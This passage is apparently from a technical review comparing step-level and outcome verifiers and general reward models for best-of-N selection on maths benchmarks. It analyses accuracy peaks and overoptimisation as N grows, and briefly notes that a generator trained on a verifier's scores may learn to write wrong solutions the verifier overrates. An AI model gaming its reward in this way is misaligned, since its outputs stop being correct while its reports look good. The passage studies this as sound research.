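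| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |

(AP exams are taken by American high-school students for college credit.)

On the AMC, both verifiers scored far above majority voting but only about four percentage points apart. That gap is three or four questions out of 84, too few to say which verifier is better on this kind of problem.

On the three AP exams, the outcome verifier did worse than majority voting. Voting does well when the generator usually reaches the right answer, so these questions were mostly easier for the generator. The outcome verifier apparently selected wrong answers with high scores over right answers that were common among the samples. This fits the trouble on easy MATH problems, although results at a single N can't show whether accuracy was falling as N grew.

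### The same solutions with three kinds of label

The two large verifiers were trained on different solutions as well as different labels. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with base models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. More human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large step-level verifier to label the solutions instead.

They sampled solutions from a small generator and labelled each one in three ways:

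- **Final answer:** the solution counts as right if its final answer matches the key.
- **Whole solution:** it counts as right if the large verifier finds no mistake in any step.
- **Steps:** the large verifier labels each step, up to the first mistake.

A step counted as a mistake if the large verifier gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. For each kind of label, the researchers trained verifiers with three random seeds on 200 solutions per problem and plotted accuracy for N up to about 1,000.

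Step labels gave the best verifier, whole-solution labels the next best, and final-answer labels the worst. The training solutions were identical, so the differences must come from the labels. Whole-solution labels differ from final-answer labels mainly in rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels also show where the mistake is. Both kinds of information seem to improve selection.

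It is debatable which outcome verifier is the fairer baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer the one with whole-solution labels, because they think MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they invite readers to decide. On tasks where only the final answer is easy to check, the verifier with final-answer labels is closer to what a developer would have.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the near tie between step-level and outcome supervision on GSM8K to the amount of labelling, since a little step-level supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Its dataset, PRM800K, covers 48 times as many solutions as Uesato and colleagues had labelled.

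The small experiment helps explain the gap in accuracy, but it does not explain the decline on easy problems. Lightman and colleagues mention no peak in any of the three curves and do not split these results by difficulty. It is unknown whether the small outcome verifiers declined on easy problems, or whether better labels would have prevented a decline.

### Was it the step labels or the choice of solutions?

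For the question of peaks, the most important difference between the two large verifiers may be how the researchers chose which solutions to label. Most of PRM800K comes from ten rounds of active learning. In each round, the researchers sampled solutions, ranked them with the current best step-level verifier, and sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to the annotators. They then retrained the verifier on all the labels collected so far. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer.

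This procedure deliberately looks for decoys, which best-of-N finds by accident when it searches a large pool for the highest score. The researchers ran much the same search while training the step-level verifier and corrected its mistakes. The outcome verifier trained on random solutions, without such correction. This difference in training may explain why the step-level verifier held steady on easy problems, and an outcome verifier trained the same way might have done so too.

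There is some evidence against this explanation. Lightman and colleagues tried training an outcome verifier on the PRM800K solutions mixed with random ones, and it did no better than the original. But the solutions in PRM800K were wrong ones that the step-level verifier had scored highly, and an outcome verifier may well have different weaknesses. A fairer test would be to find the wrong solutions that the outcome verifier scores highest, label them as wrong, retrain it, and repeat. The paper includes no such experiment. Its small-scale test of active learning, which made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient, used only step-level verifiers.

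The outcome verifier was trained on about 16 times as many solutions as the step-level verifier, so training set size is unlikely to explain its weakness.

False positives affect both training and testing. During training, final-answer labels reward some faulty reasoning. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with human step labels, contain at least one wrong step but end in the right answer. In some of these, the model recovered from its mistake.

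At test time, however, the grader accepts such solutions, which puts a step-level verifier that scores them low at a disadvantage. In the same paper, step-level verifiers predicted the final result especially poorly for these solutions. If similar solutions were common in the MATH pool, Lightman and colleagues' step-level verifier led despite this disadvantage.

The appendix also shows four wrong solutions that the step-scoring verifier failed to catch, on problems the generator solves between 9% and 19% of the time. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the matching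 colour to choose from.

At N = 1,860, the step-level verifier selected a wrong solution on 109 problems. The paper does not report coverage, so it's unclear how many of these problems had a correct solution among the samples.

One step-level verifier, trained partly on its own worst mistakes, showed no decline on easy problems up to N = 1,860, while an outcome verifier without that training seemed to decline slightly. This does not show that step labels prevent peaks. They may have helped, but the choice of training solutions may have helped too, and a decline could still appear at larger N. The results also do not show that outcome verifiers must peak, since this one reportedly did not on the full set of problems.

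Later comparisons control for some of these differences but provide little evidence about peaks. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, both kinds of verifier start from the same base model and train on PRM800K. The step-level verifier again does better on GSM8K and MATH, but the experiment stops at N = 16. Across 14 subject areas outside this setting, the two perform about equally well. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* also compares verifiers built from one base model and finds that the step-level verifier's lead grows with N. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of label in a single verifier. The combined verifier outperforms both separate verifiers when trained on PRM800K, but adding outcome labels does not significantly improve results on another dataset.

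## What curves did later verifiers trained for mathematics produce?

Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4 and about 800,000 human step labels. Most later verifiers started from smaller models, many of them open, and learned from program-generated labels. Some of their selection curves rise up to the largest N tested, and some flatten out. Two groups report that accuracy fell at large N, but neither gives figures for the peak or the fall.

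### Automatic step labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human annotators with Monte Carlo labelling, which counts a step as good if any of eight attempts to finish the solution from there reaches the right answer. It scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

This test is lenient because a step passes if any attempt continuing from it reaches the right answer. If attempts from a faulty step still reach the right answer 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of passing with four attempts and 57% with eight. Shao and colleagues compared the labels for 160 steps with their own judgement. With four attempts per step, the labels were right 86% of the time, and more attempts made them less accurate.

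In one of their examples, from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, the step-level verifier picked a solution with the right answer but an error in one step. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the question asks for the thirteenth term, which is −18. The solution, picked from 256, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference, but the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The error cancels because the two sums differ only by the seventh term. The verifier gave the wrong step 0.85. The outcome verifier that they trained for comparison gave this solution 0.73, below the 0.84 it gave a solution ending in −8.

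Shao and colleagues plotted selection curves for N from 1 to 256. On GSM8K, they used LLaMA2-70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, as both the generator and the starting point for the verifiers. Accuracy rose with N. They repeated the experiment with 7-billion-parameter generators and verifiers, probably on the same benchmark, and reported that the verifiers "show a decreasing trend". They describe the verifiers together, without excepting the step-level one, so step labels apparently did not prevent a downturn at this size.

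The paper's text gives no accuracies for the falling curves, but its results for another pair of 7-billion-parameter models, a generator and a verifier both built on Mistral-7B, give a rough idea of how much a verifier helped. This generator solved 77.9% of GSM8K with a single guess. At N = 256 the step-level verifier raised that to 87.1%, compared with 83.9% for majority voting. The paper reports only this one value of N for the pair, so accuracy might have been higher at N = 32, but even at N = 256 the verifier beat a single guess by 9.2 percentage points.

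A small verifier did much worse with a strong generator. A 7-billion-parameter verifier choosing among the 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions did worse than majority voting. Something similar happened on MATH-500 after Shao and colleagues improved the Mistral generator by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores as the reward. Before that training, the step-level verifier led majority voting by 37.3% to 35.1% at N = 256. Afterwards it trailed by 41.1% to 42.3%, though it stayed ahead on GSM8K. They suspect that the verifier was too weak for the improved generator. Another possibility is that training on the verifier's scores taught the generator to write wrong solutions that the verifier overrates.

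In 2021, a vote among the highest-ranked solutions had beaten the single top-ranked one. Shao and colleagues tried a vote at N = 256, weighted by the step-level verifier's scores, with three large generators. With every generator, the weighted vote was about a point less accurate than the top-ranked solution on GSM8K and about a point more accurate on MATH-500. The top score was therefore probably less reliable on MATH-500.

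*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the other paper that reports a fall in accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues independently developed a way to label steps automatically, which they call MiPS (model-induced process supervision), and used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They tested N from 2 to 128 on GSM8K, MATH and a programming benchmark, and found that several verifiers lost accuracy when N was high. They do not identify these verifiers, so some of the falling curves may be for programming. But each curve averages five verifiers trained from different random seeds, so a single bad training run is unlikely to have caused the fall.

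Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to what amount to decoys, which they take as a sign that the verifier generalises badly. Consistent with this, their outcome verifier for MATH did best after a fifth of one pass through its training data, and longer training made it worse.

Wang and colleagues also labeled each step by the share of attempts that succeeded from it, rather than by whether any did. An imperfect generator often fails even from a correct step, so these labels tend to be too low, and a low score is not very informative. Math-Shepherd's labels tend to be too high, which makes a high score less informative. Wang and colleagues therefore scored a solution by its highest step score. With one 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, they got 80.3% accuracy using their own labels and the highest step score, and 79.2% using Math-Shepherd's labels and the lowest step score. Swapping the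 two scoring rules lowered accuracy by one to three points.

Since best-of-N depends on the highest scores, labels that tend to be too high could well lead a verifier to give some wrong solutions high scores. But scoring a solution by its highest-scoring step can also inflate those scores, because every extra step gives a wrong solution another chance at a high score. It is also unclear whether the step-level verifiers were among those whose accuracy fell with more samples.

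### Two outcome verifiers built on LLaMA2-7B

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) comes closest to repeating the 2021 experiment. Yu, Gao and Wang mainly studied how to guide a solution while the generator is still writing it, but they also tested plain best-of-N. They followed Cobbe and colleagues' setup closely, including the calculator and the 100 training solutions per problem. The main difference was the base model, LLaMA2-7B instead of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3.

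Accuracy rose from 65.5% at N = 20 to 70.1% at 50, 70.5% at 80 and 71.9% at 100. With Mistral-7B it rose from 81.8% at N = 20 to 84.7% at 100. Yu and colleagues repeated the sampling three times and found standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.7 points, so the overall rise is much larger than the variation between repeats. However, accuracy was also still rising at N = 100 in 2021, so this experiment, which stops well short of N = 400, reproduces only the undisputed part of the earlier curve.

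They also trained a step-level verifier for LLaMA2-7B on the same solutions, with step labels from GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% at N = 20 to 70.8% at N = 100, starting slightly above the outcome verifier's and ending slightly below it. Yu and colleagues suggest that with more samples, the outcome verifier more often selects solutions that reach the right answer by faulty steps, which the grader accepts. The gap between the two verifiers changed by only about two points in total, so the reversal may also be chance.

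Hosseini and colleagues got a very different curve from an outcome verifier on the same base model and benchmark. They report that it "fails to effectively search" among more than four candidates. This wording leaves unclear whether accuracy levelled off or fell after N = 4. Either way, accuracy improved little or not at all in a range where Yu and colleagues' verifier was still gaining several points.

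The label type can't explain the difference, since both verifiers learned from final answers. But Hosseini and colleagues trained on 48 solutions per problem, while Yu and colleagues used 100. Hosseini and colleagues also saved computation by training only a small set of added parameters, called LoRA adapters, a shortcut Yu and colleagues don't mention. Neither paper varies these choices one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The two results do show that knowing a verifier is an outcome verifier on LLaMA2-7B isn't enough to predict the shape of its curve.

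Hosseini and colleagues recommend a verifier, V-STaR, trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Training makes the right solution more probable under the model and the wrong one less probable, and at test time a solution's score is its probability. They collected the pairs in three rounds, each time from an improved generator. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off from N = 16, with no reported fall up to N = 64.

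Hosseini and colleagues also drew larger samples from a pool of 1,000 solutions per problem. Above N = 64, V-STaR's lead over majority voting began to shrink slightly. They compare this to the decay that Cobbe and colleagues reported, but the two findings are not equivalent, because a lead also shrinks if voting improves while the verifier stays level. They do not report that V-STaR's own accuracy fell.

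### Verifiers that write out a check

Most verifiers read a solution and output a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had the verifier write a step-by-step check of the solution, then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. They call this method GenRM-CoT, where CoT stands for chain of thought, meaning reasoning that a model writes out.

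One of their GSM8K examples is a clear decoy. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. He also takes two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, so he pays $26 in total and saves $34. The sampled solution leaves out the word "each", prices the pair at $8 and gives the answer 42. A score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT detected the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

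Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of verifier on GSM8K alone, using Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, then tested them on MATH-500 with solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The generator solved 28% of the problems by itself, and GenRM-CoT raised this to 44.6% at N = 32. GenRM-CoT needed about five solutions to match the score-only verifier's accuracy with 32. A version that answers "Yes" or "No" without writing a check did about as well as the score-only verifier, or slightly better, so the written check seems to account for most of GenRM-CoT's advantage over the score-only verifier.

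They describe no fall in accuracy for either verifier, but 32 is a small N, especially for problems much harder than those in the training set. Larger values would soon take a lot of compute with this method, because the verifier already writes 1,024 checks per problem at N = 32.

### A verifier with 1.1 billion parameters

In *VerifierQ*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024) tried to correct overestimated scores directly, using TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. In early tests, they had found that changing one critical token to make a step wrong could raise its score above that of the correct version. Ordinary training moves each step's score towards that step's label. VerifierQ uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to move the score towards the average of the step's label and the best predicted score for the next step. An additional penalty holds down scores that the data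 do not support.

VerifierQ was trained on the Math-Shepherd labels and tested with 256 sampled solutions per problem. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose with N and ended above both majority voting and an ordinary step-level verifier. On MATH-500, every verifier tested stayed below majority voting, which the paper attributes to the small model. The rise on GSM8K seems at odds with the fall that Shao and colleagues saw in larger verifiers trained on the same kind of labels. The generator may partly explain the difference, since a weak one leaves more room for gains on hard problems, which can hide a loss on easy ones.

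The published curves are also rolling averages over 20 steps. If each step is one value of N, this smoothing can lower a peak and shift it to a larger N. In the decoy model with p = 0.2 and d = 0.005, accuracy peaks at 89.8% at N = 17, but the average over the latest 20 values of N peaks at 88.3% at N = 30. A shallow peak at a smaller N could disappear.

### The curves side by side

| Verifier | Generator | Benchmark | N | Shape | Accuracies in the text |
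|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: step-level and outcome, LLaMA2-70B | LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 1–256 | Rising | At 256: step-level 93.2%, outcome 91.8%, voting 88.0% |
| Shao and colleagues: 7B verifiers | 7B | Probably GSM8K | 1–256 | Downturn | None for peak or fall |
| Shao and colleagues: step-level and outcome, LLemma-34B | LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 1–256 | No fall mentioned | At 256: step-level 44.5%, outcome 40.4%, voting 39.4% |
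| Wang and colleagues: step-level and outcome, PaLM 2 | PaLM 2 | GSM8K, MATH, programming | 2–128 | Downturn for several | None for peak or fall |
| Yu and colleagues: outcome, LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 20–100 | Rising | 65.5% to 71.9% |
| Yu and colleagues: step-level, LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 20 and 100 | Rising | 66.4% to 70.8% |
| Yu and colleagues: outcome, Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 20 and 100 | Rising | 81.8% to 84.7% |
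| Hosseini and colleagues: V-STaR, LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 1–64 and beyond | Plateau from 16 | None |
| Hosseini and colleagues: outcome, LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 1–64 | Plateau or downturn after 4 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues: GenRM-CoT, Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | MATH-500 | Up to 32 | Rising | 28% to 44.6% |
| Qi and colleagues: VerifierQ, TinyLlama 1.1B | TinyLlama 1.1B | GSM8K | Up to 256 | Rising (smoothed) | None |
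| Qi and colleagues: VerifierQ, TinyLlama 1.1B | TinyLlama 1.1B | MATH-500 | Up to 256 | Not stated, below voting | None |

Except possibly for V-STaR's longest curve, these experiments all used fewer than the 400 solutions at which accuracy peaked in 2021, so the rising curves might still fall at larger N. The two reported downturns began at a smaller N than in 2021, since those tests ended at 256 and 128 solutions.

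### The same verifiers at 8 and 64 solutions

Nearly every row of the table has its own generator, so differences between rows are hard to interpret. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares twelve verifiers on solutions from a single generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, at N = 8 and N = 64. Eleven of the verifiers are step-level, and the other, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, is an outcome verifier.

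Only three benchmarks appear at both values of N. Two of them are GaoKao 2023, a set of 385 problems in English from Chinese college entrance exams, and OlympiadBench, which is harder. The team reports MATH-500 only at N = 64. All figures are percentages:

| Selection method | GaoKao, N = 8 | GaoKao, N = 64 | Olympiad, N = 8 | Olympiad, N = 64 | MATH-500, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.5 | 73.8 | 44.4 | 51.1 | 84.2 |
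| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 70.1 | 70.9 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 81.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 70.6 | 70.1 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 79.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 70.6 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 45.9 | 82.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 70.9 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 71.9 | 71.2 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 84.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 40.0 | 76.0 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 76.2 |
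| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 71.4 | 72.5 | 41.6 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 71.2 | 74.8 | 44.0 | 48.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.5 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 75.1 | 77.7 | 49.9 | 54.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3 | 77.4 | 48.1 | 55.3 | 87.8 |

On GaoKao, five of the twelve verifiers lost accuracy between N = 8 and N = 64, while majority voting gained 1.3 points. The losses were small, from 0.3 to 1.8 points (one to seven problems), and even the largest is within the range of chance. If 19 problems had gone from right to wrong and 12 the other way, its standard error would be about 1.4 points. All twelve verifiers ranked solutions from the same generator, so the five losses are not independent evidence.

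On OlympiadBench, every verifier gained accuracy from the additional solutions, but all except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B gained less than majority voting did. Majority voting gained 6.7 points and Math-Shepherd's verifier only 3.5, while coverage rose by 13.9.

On the third benchmark, Minerva Math, all twelve verifiers fell, by between 2.2 and 8.8 points, but majority voting also fell, by 6.6 points, so the decline can't be attributed to the verifiers alone. Voting accuracy normally changes slowly once there are several samples. This drop and a rise of similar size on OlympiadBench therefore suggest that the two runs differed in more than N. The sampling settings or the grading may have changed. If so, the comparison on the other two benchmarks is also weaker.

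On MATH-500 at N = 64, eight of the twelve verifiers did worse than majority voting. Math-Shepherd's verifier solved 23 fewer problems than voting. Most of these verifiers were already behind at N = 8, so the large N alone does not explain the result. On the full MATH test set at N = 8, eight of the twelve were also below voting, and Math-Shepherd's verifier scored 85.4% against 87.1% for voting. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B worsened most clearly relative to voting, from 1.4 points ahead on the full set at N = 8 to 2.2 points behind on MATH-500 at N = 64.

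Math-Shepherd's verifier seems to have done poorly more because of its base model than because of its labels. The Qwen team trained a second verifier on the same public Math-Shepherd labels, but started from its own Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. This verifier scored 84.2% on MATH-500, the same as voting and 4.6 points above the original verifier. A verifier trained from the same Qwen model on human labels from PRM800K did no better, at 83.6%.

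A verifier also needs to be strong enough for its generator, as Shao and colleagues had found. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority voting by 1.4 points on average at N = 8 when the generator had 7 billion parameters, but fell 0.3 points behind when the generator had 72 billion.

Some of the step-level verifiers may have been scoring the final answer more than the individual steps. Four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, each gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so the Qwen team concludes that these verifiers had shifted towards scoring outcomes.

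The best-of-64 results also include the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. Ten verifiers beat voting on the AIME, most of them by one question out of 30, and none beat it on the AMC. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B solved 11 AIME questions, compared with seven for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and five for voting. On the easier MATH-500, however, it did much worse than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Lightman and colleagues had also found that their outcome verifier was weak on the easiest problems.

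The Qwen team summarises each verifier by its average over six benchmarks, giving the AIME the same weight as MATH-500, so one AIME question moves the average by more than half a point. Averaging also hides opposite changes on individual benchmarks. Over the three benchmarks with results at both values of N, Math-Shepherd's verifier fell from 49.6% to 48.8% on average, but it gained 3.5 points on OlympiadBench and lost 0.5 on GaoKao and 5.5 on Minerva Math.

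## How early do general-purpose reward models turn down on mathematics?

Most of the verifiers described so far were trained on maths solutions labelled right or wrong. General-purpose reward models are trained on people's choices between replies on many subjects, but researchers have often used them to pick maths solutions. The clearest declines come from small reward models on GSM8K. In one experiment accuracy peaked at 256 samples or fewer, and in another it had fallen below single-sample accuracy by N = 8,192. Several larger reward models did far better over the same range.

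### What a preference score measures

To train a reward model, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to score the preferred one higher. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores of 3 for solution A and 1 for solution B imply an 88% chance that A beats B, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Unlike an outcome verifier's score, the score therefore doesn't estimate the chance that a solution is right. This alone does no harm in best-of-N, which only compares solutions to the same problem.

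General-purpose reward models learn from labels that record which reply someone preferred, and they have to infer why. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, point out that reward models often rely on length, formatting or style. A longer reply may well be better in ordinary conversation, but a pool of a thousand maths solutions will probably contain some that are long, tidy and wrong.

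Some researchers used general-purpose reward models on maths partly because the models were easy to get. Developers had already built them for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to earn higher scores, and many were public. Other researchers wanted to study the reward models themselves, and maths problems have answer keys to check the scores against. With everyday preferences, it is hard to tell whether a high-scoring reply is better.

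General-purpose reward models can be useful on mathematics when N is small. *AceMath* (2024) reports best-of-8 results for four of them, with accuracies of 95.1% to 95.9% on GSM8K and 74.2% to 79.0% on MATH-500. InternLM2-7B came third on GSM8K but first on MATH-500. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that, on GSM8K, the original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored a wrong solution above the reference solution in more than 12% of cases, and that the next version did much better.

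### Four reward models at up to 8,192 samples

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested values of N up to 8,192, much larger than in the 2021 experiment. They generated about 20,000 solutions to each problem at temperature 1, then drew 50 random subsets for each N. Their problems included the GSM8K test set and 512 random test problems from MATH. The generators were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

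The comparison covered four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters, from the open chatbot project OpenAssistant), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion). When OASST selected solutions on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while OASST's score for the selected solution kept rising.

The table gives the relative change in accuracy from a single sample to N = 8,192. If a generator solves 40% of the problems with one sample, a change of −12.1% means that best-of-8,192 solves 35.2%.

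| Benchmark and generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Small | −4.9% | +5.3% | +20.0% | +8.4% |
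| MATH, Mistral-7B | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

On GSM8K, OASST did worse than a single random sample with all four generators. The losses are 2.2 to 6.2 times their standard errors, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker on MATH, where only the loss with Mistral-7B exceeds two standard errors and the small gain with Phi-3-Mini is within one.

A drop below single-sample accuracy is a stronger finding than a downturn alone. Best-of-8,192 selects mainly from the top hundredth of a percent of scores, so the solutions OASST ranked there must have been correct less often than the generator's average solution.

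Huang and colleagues show the peaks of the OASST curves only in plots. They tested a pessimistic selection rule, which guards against overrated outliers, and found it about as accurate as best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The rule gained 4.2% with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, which suggests that the best-of-N curve peaked at roughly that gain. A fall from there to −12.1% would erase about a sixth of the peak accuracy.

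The gains in the other three columns don't rule out an earlier peak, since a curve can fall and still end above its starting point. But Huang and colleagues report that some of the curves rose throughout, and they single out ArmoRM as a model for which this makes sense. On one GSM8K problem they examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong solution was below its highest score for a right one, so best-of-N would always get that problem right with enough samples.

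On GSM8K, larger reward models gave better results, but size can't be the whole explanation. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM beat the much larger ArmoRM with every generator. The four models also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made OASST so much worse.

Huang and colleagues also show that the N with the best guarantee for best-of-N grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the reward model's score and the true quality, measured over the generator's ordinary output. Making this error eight times smaller therefore raises that N about fourfold. This is a worst-case result, so a real curve may peak much later or never.

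### How far accuracy fell by 512 samples

Yu, Wu and Block give figures for both the peak and the fall. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and another OpenAssistant reward model, built on a language model called DeBERTa. They doubled N from 1 to 512:

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at N = 512 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 7.7 |
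| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

Accuracy must have peaked at N = 256 or earlier, since 256 was the highest N tested below 512, but the text doesn't give the exact peak. Accuracy with the 2021 GSM8K verifier was still rising at N = 256.

On GSM8K, accuracy falls by about 100 of the 1,319 test problems, too many for chance to explain. On MATH-500, it falls by 15 problems. If 35 answers had gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the 3-point fall would be only twice that. Measuring the fall from the highest point of a noisy curve also exaggerates it a little.

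Two small reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, were trained on more recent data, but accuracy on GSM8K still rose and then fell as they chose from more samples. The OpenAssistant model performed better than either, so Yu, Wu and Block used it for most of their tests.

#### Wrong answers or wrong format?

Some of the decline may come from how the experiment graded answers. The prompt told the generator to put its final number after a special marker. Yu, Wu and Block note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, but some don't follow the required format. They add that filtering those out helps. The grader therefore seems to have rejected some right answers because of their format. If the reward model preferred solutions that ignored the format, measured accuracy would fall with N even if the mathematics did not get worse.

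Length could have a similar effect. The experiment cut off GSM8K solutions after 500 tokens and MATH-500 solutions after 1,024. A reward model that gives detailed solutions higher scores may select more solutions that were cut off before reaching an answer.

The MATH-500 accuracies make this a serious concern. A generator that reaches 79% on GSM8K should score higher than 11.5% on MATH-500, even with a poor selector. Shao and colleagues' Mistral generator, about as good on GSM8K, reached 35.1% on MATH-500 by majority voting. In the same experiment, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics, fell to 1.7% at N = 512. Many of those tasks are multiple choice, so random guessing should score much higher. Most of the selected solutions probably gave no answer that the grader could read.

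However, the paper's examples include real mathematical errors. In one problem, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month and repays him after three months. A highly scored solution treats the rate as annual, also makes an arithmetic slip, and answers $105. A solution with the right answer, $106, got a low score. In another problem, a highly scored solution counts 50 birds on each of two days, when 50 is the total for both.

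The reward model's mistakes and the grading rules probably both contributed to the fall. Yu, Wu and Block don't report how many of the selected solutions were wrong and how many the grader simply couldn't parse, so the 7.7-point fall on GSM8K is best treated as an upper estimate of the loss in mathematical accuracy.

### Can a benchmark predict overoptimisation?

Overoptimisation means pushing a reward model's score higher while true quality stops improving or gets worse. Testing for it directly takes a lot of compute, because each reward model has to score hundreds of thousands of solutions. A benchmark in which the model compares a few right and wrong solutions to each problem takes less.

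RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, compares one good response with one bad one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue that its right and wrong maths solutions look different from each other, and that a single comparison is unreliable. They built RewardMATH to replace it. Reward models' scores on RewardMATH tracked overoptimisation well, while their scores on RewardBench showed almost no relation to it.

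A successor paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 benchmark designs using 14 public models, including general-purpose reward models and step-level verifiers trained for mathematics. Each model ranked 1,024 solutions per MATH-500 problem from two generators, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They fitted smooth curves to the reward model's score and to actual accuracy, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the accuracy curve. They call this ratio γ. It is near zero when the reward model's score stays close to accuracy.

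The next table shows how well four of the designs predicted γ across the 14 models, measured by r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains. In each design, a model succeeds on a problem only if it scores every right solution above every wrong one.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | r², Mistral generator | r², Llama generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One, from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
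| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is RewardBench's design, which had almost no predictive value. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, and machine-written step-by-step solutions averaged 407. A reward model can do well on such pairs by detecting whether a human or a machine wrote the solution. That clue is absent in best-of-N, where all the candidates come from the same generator.

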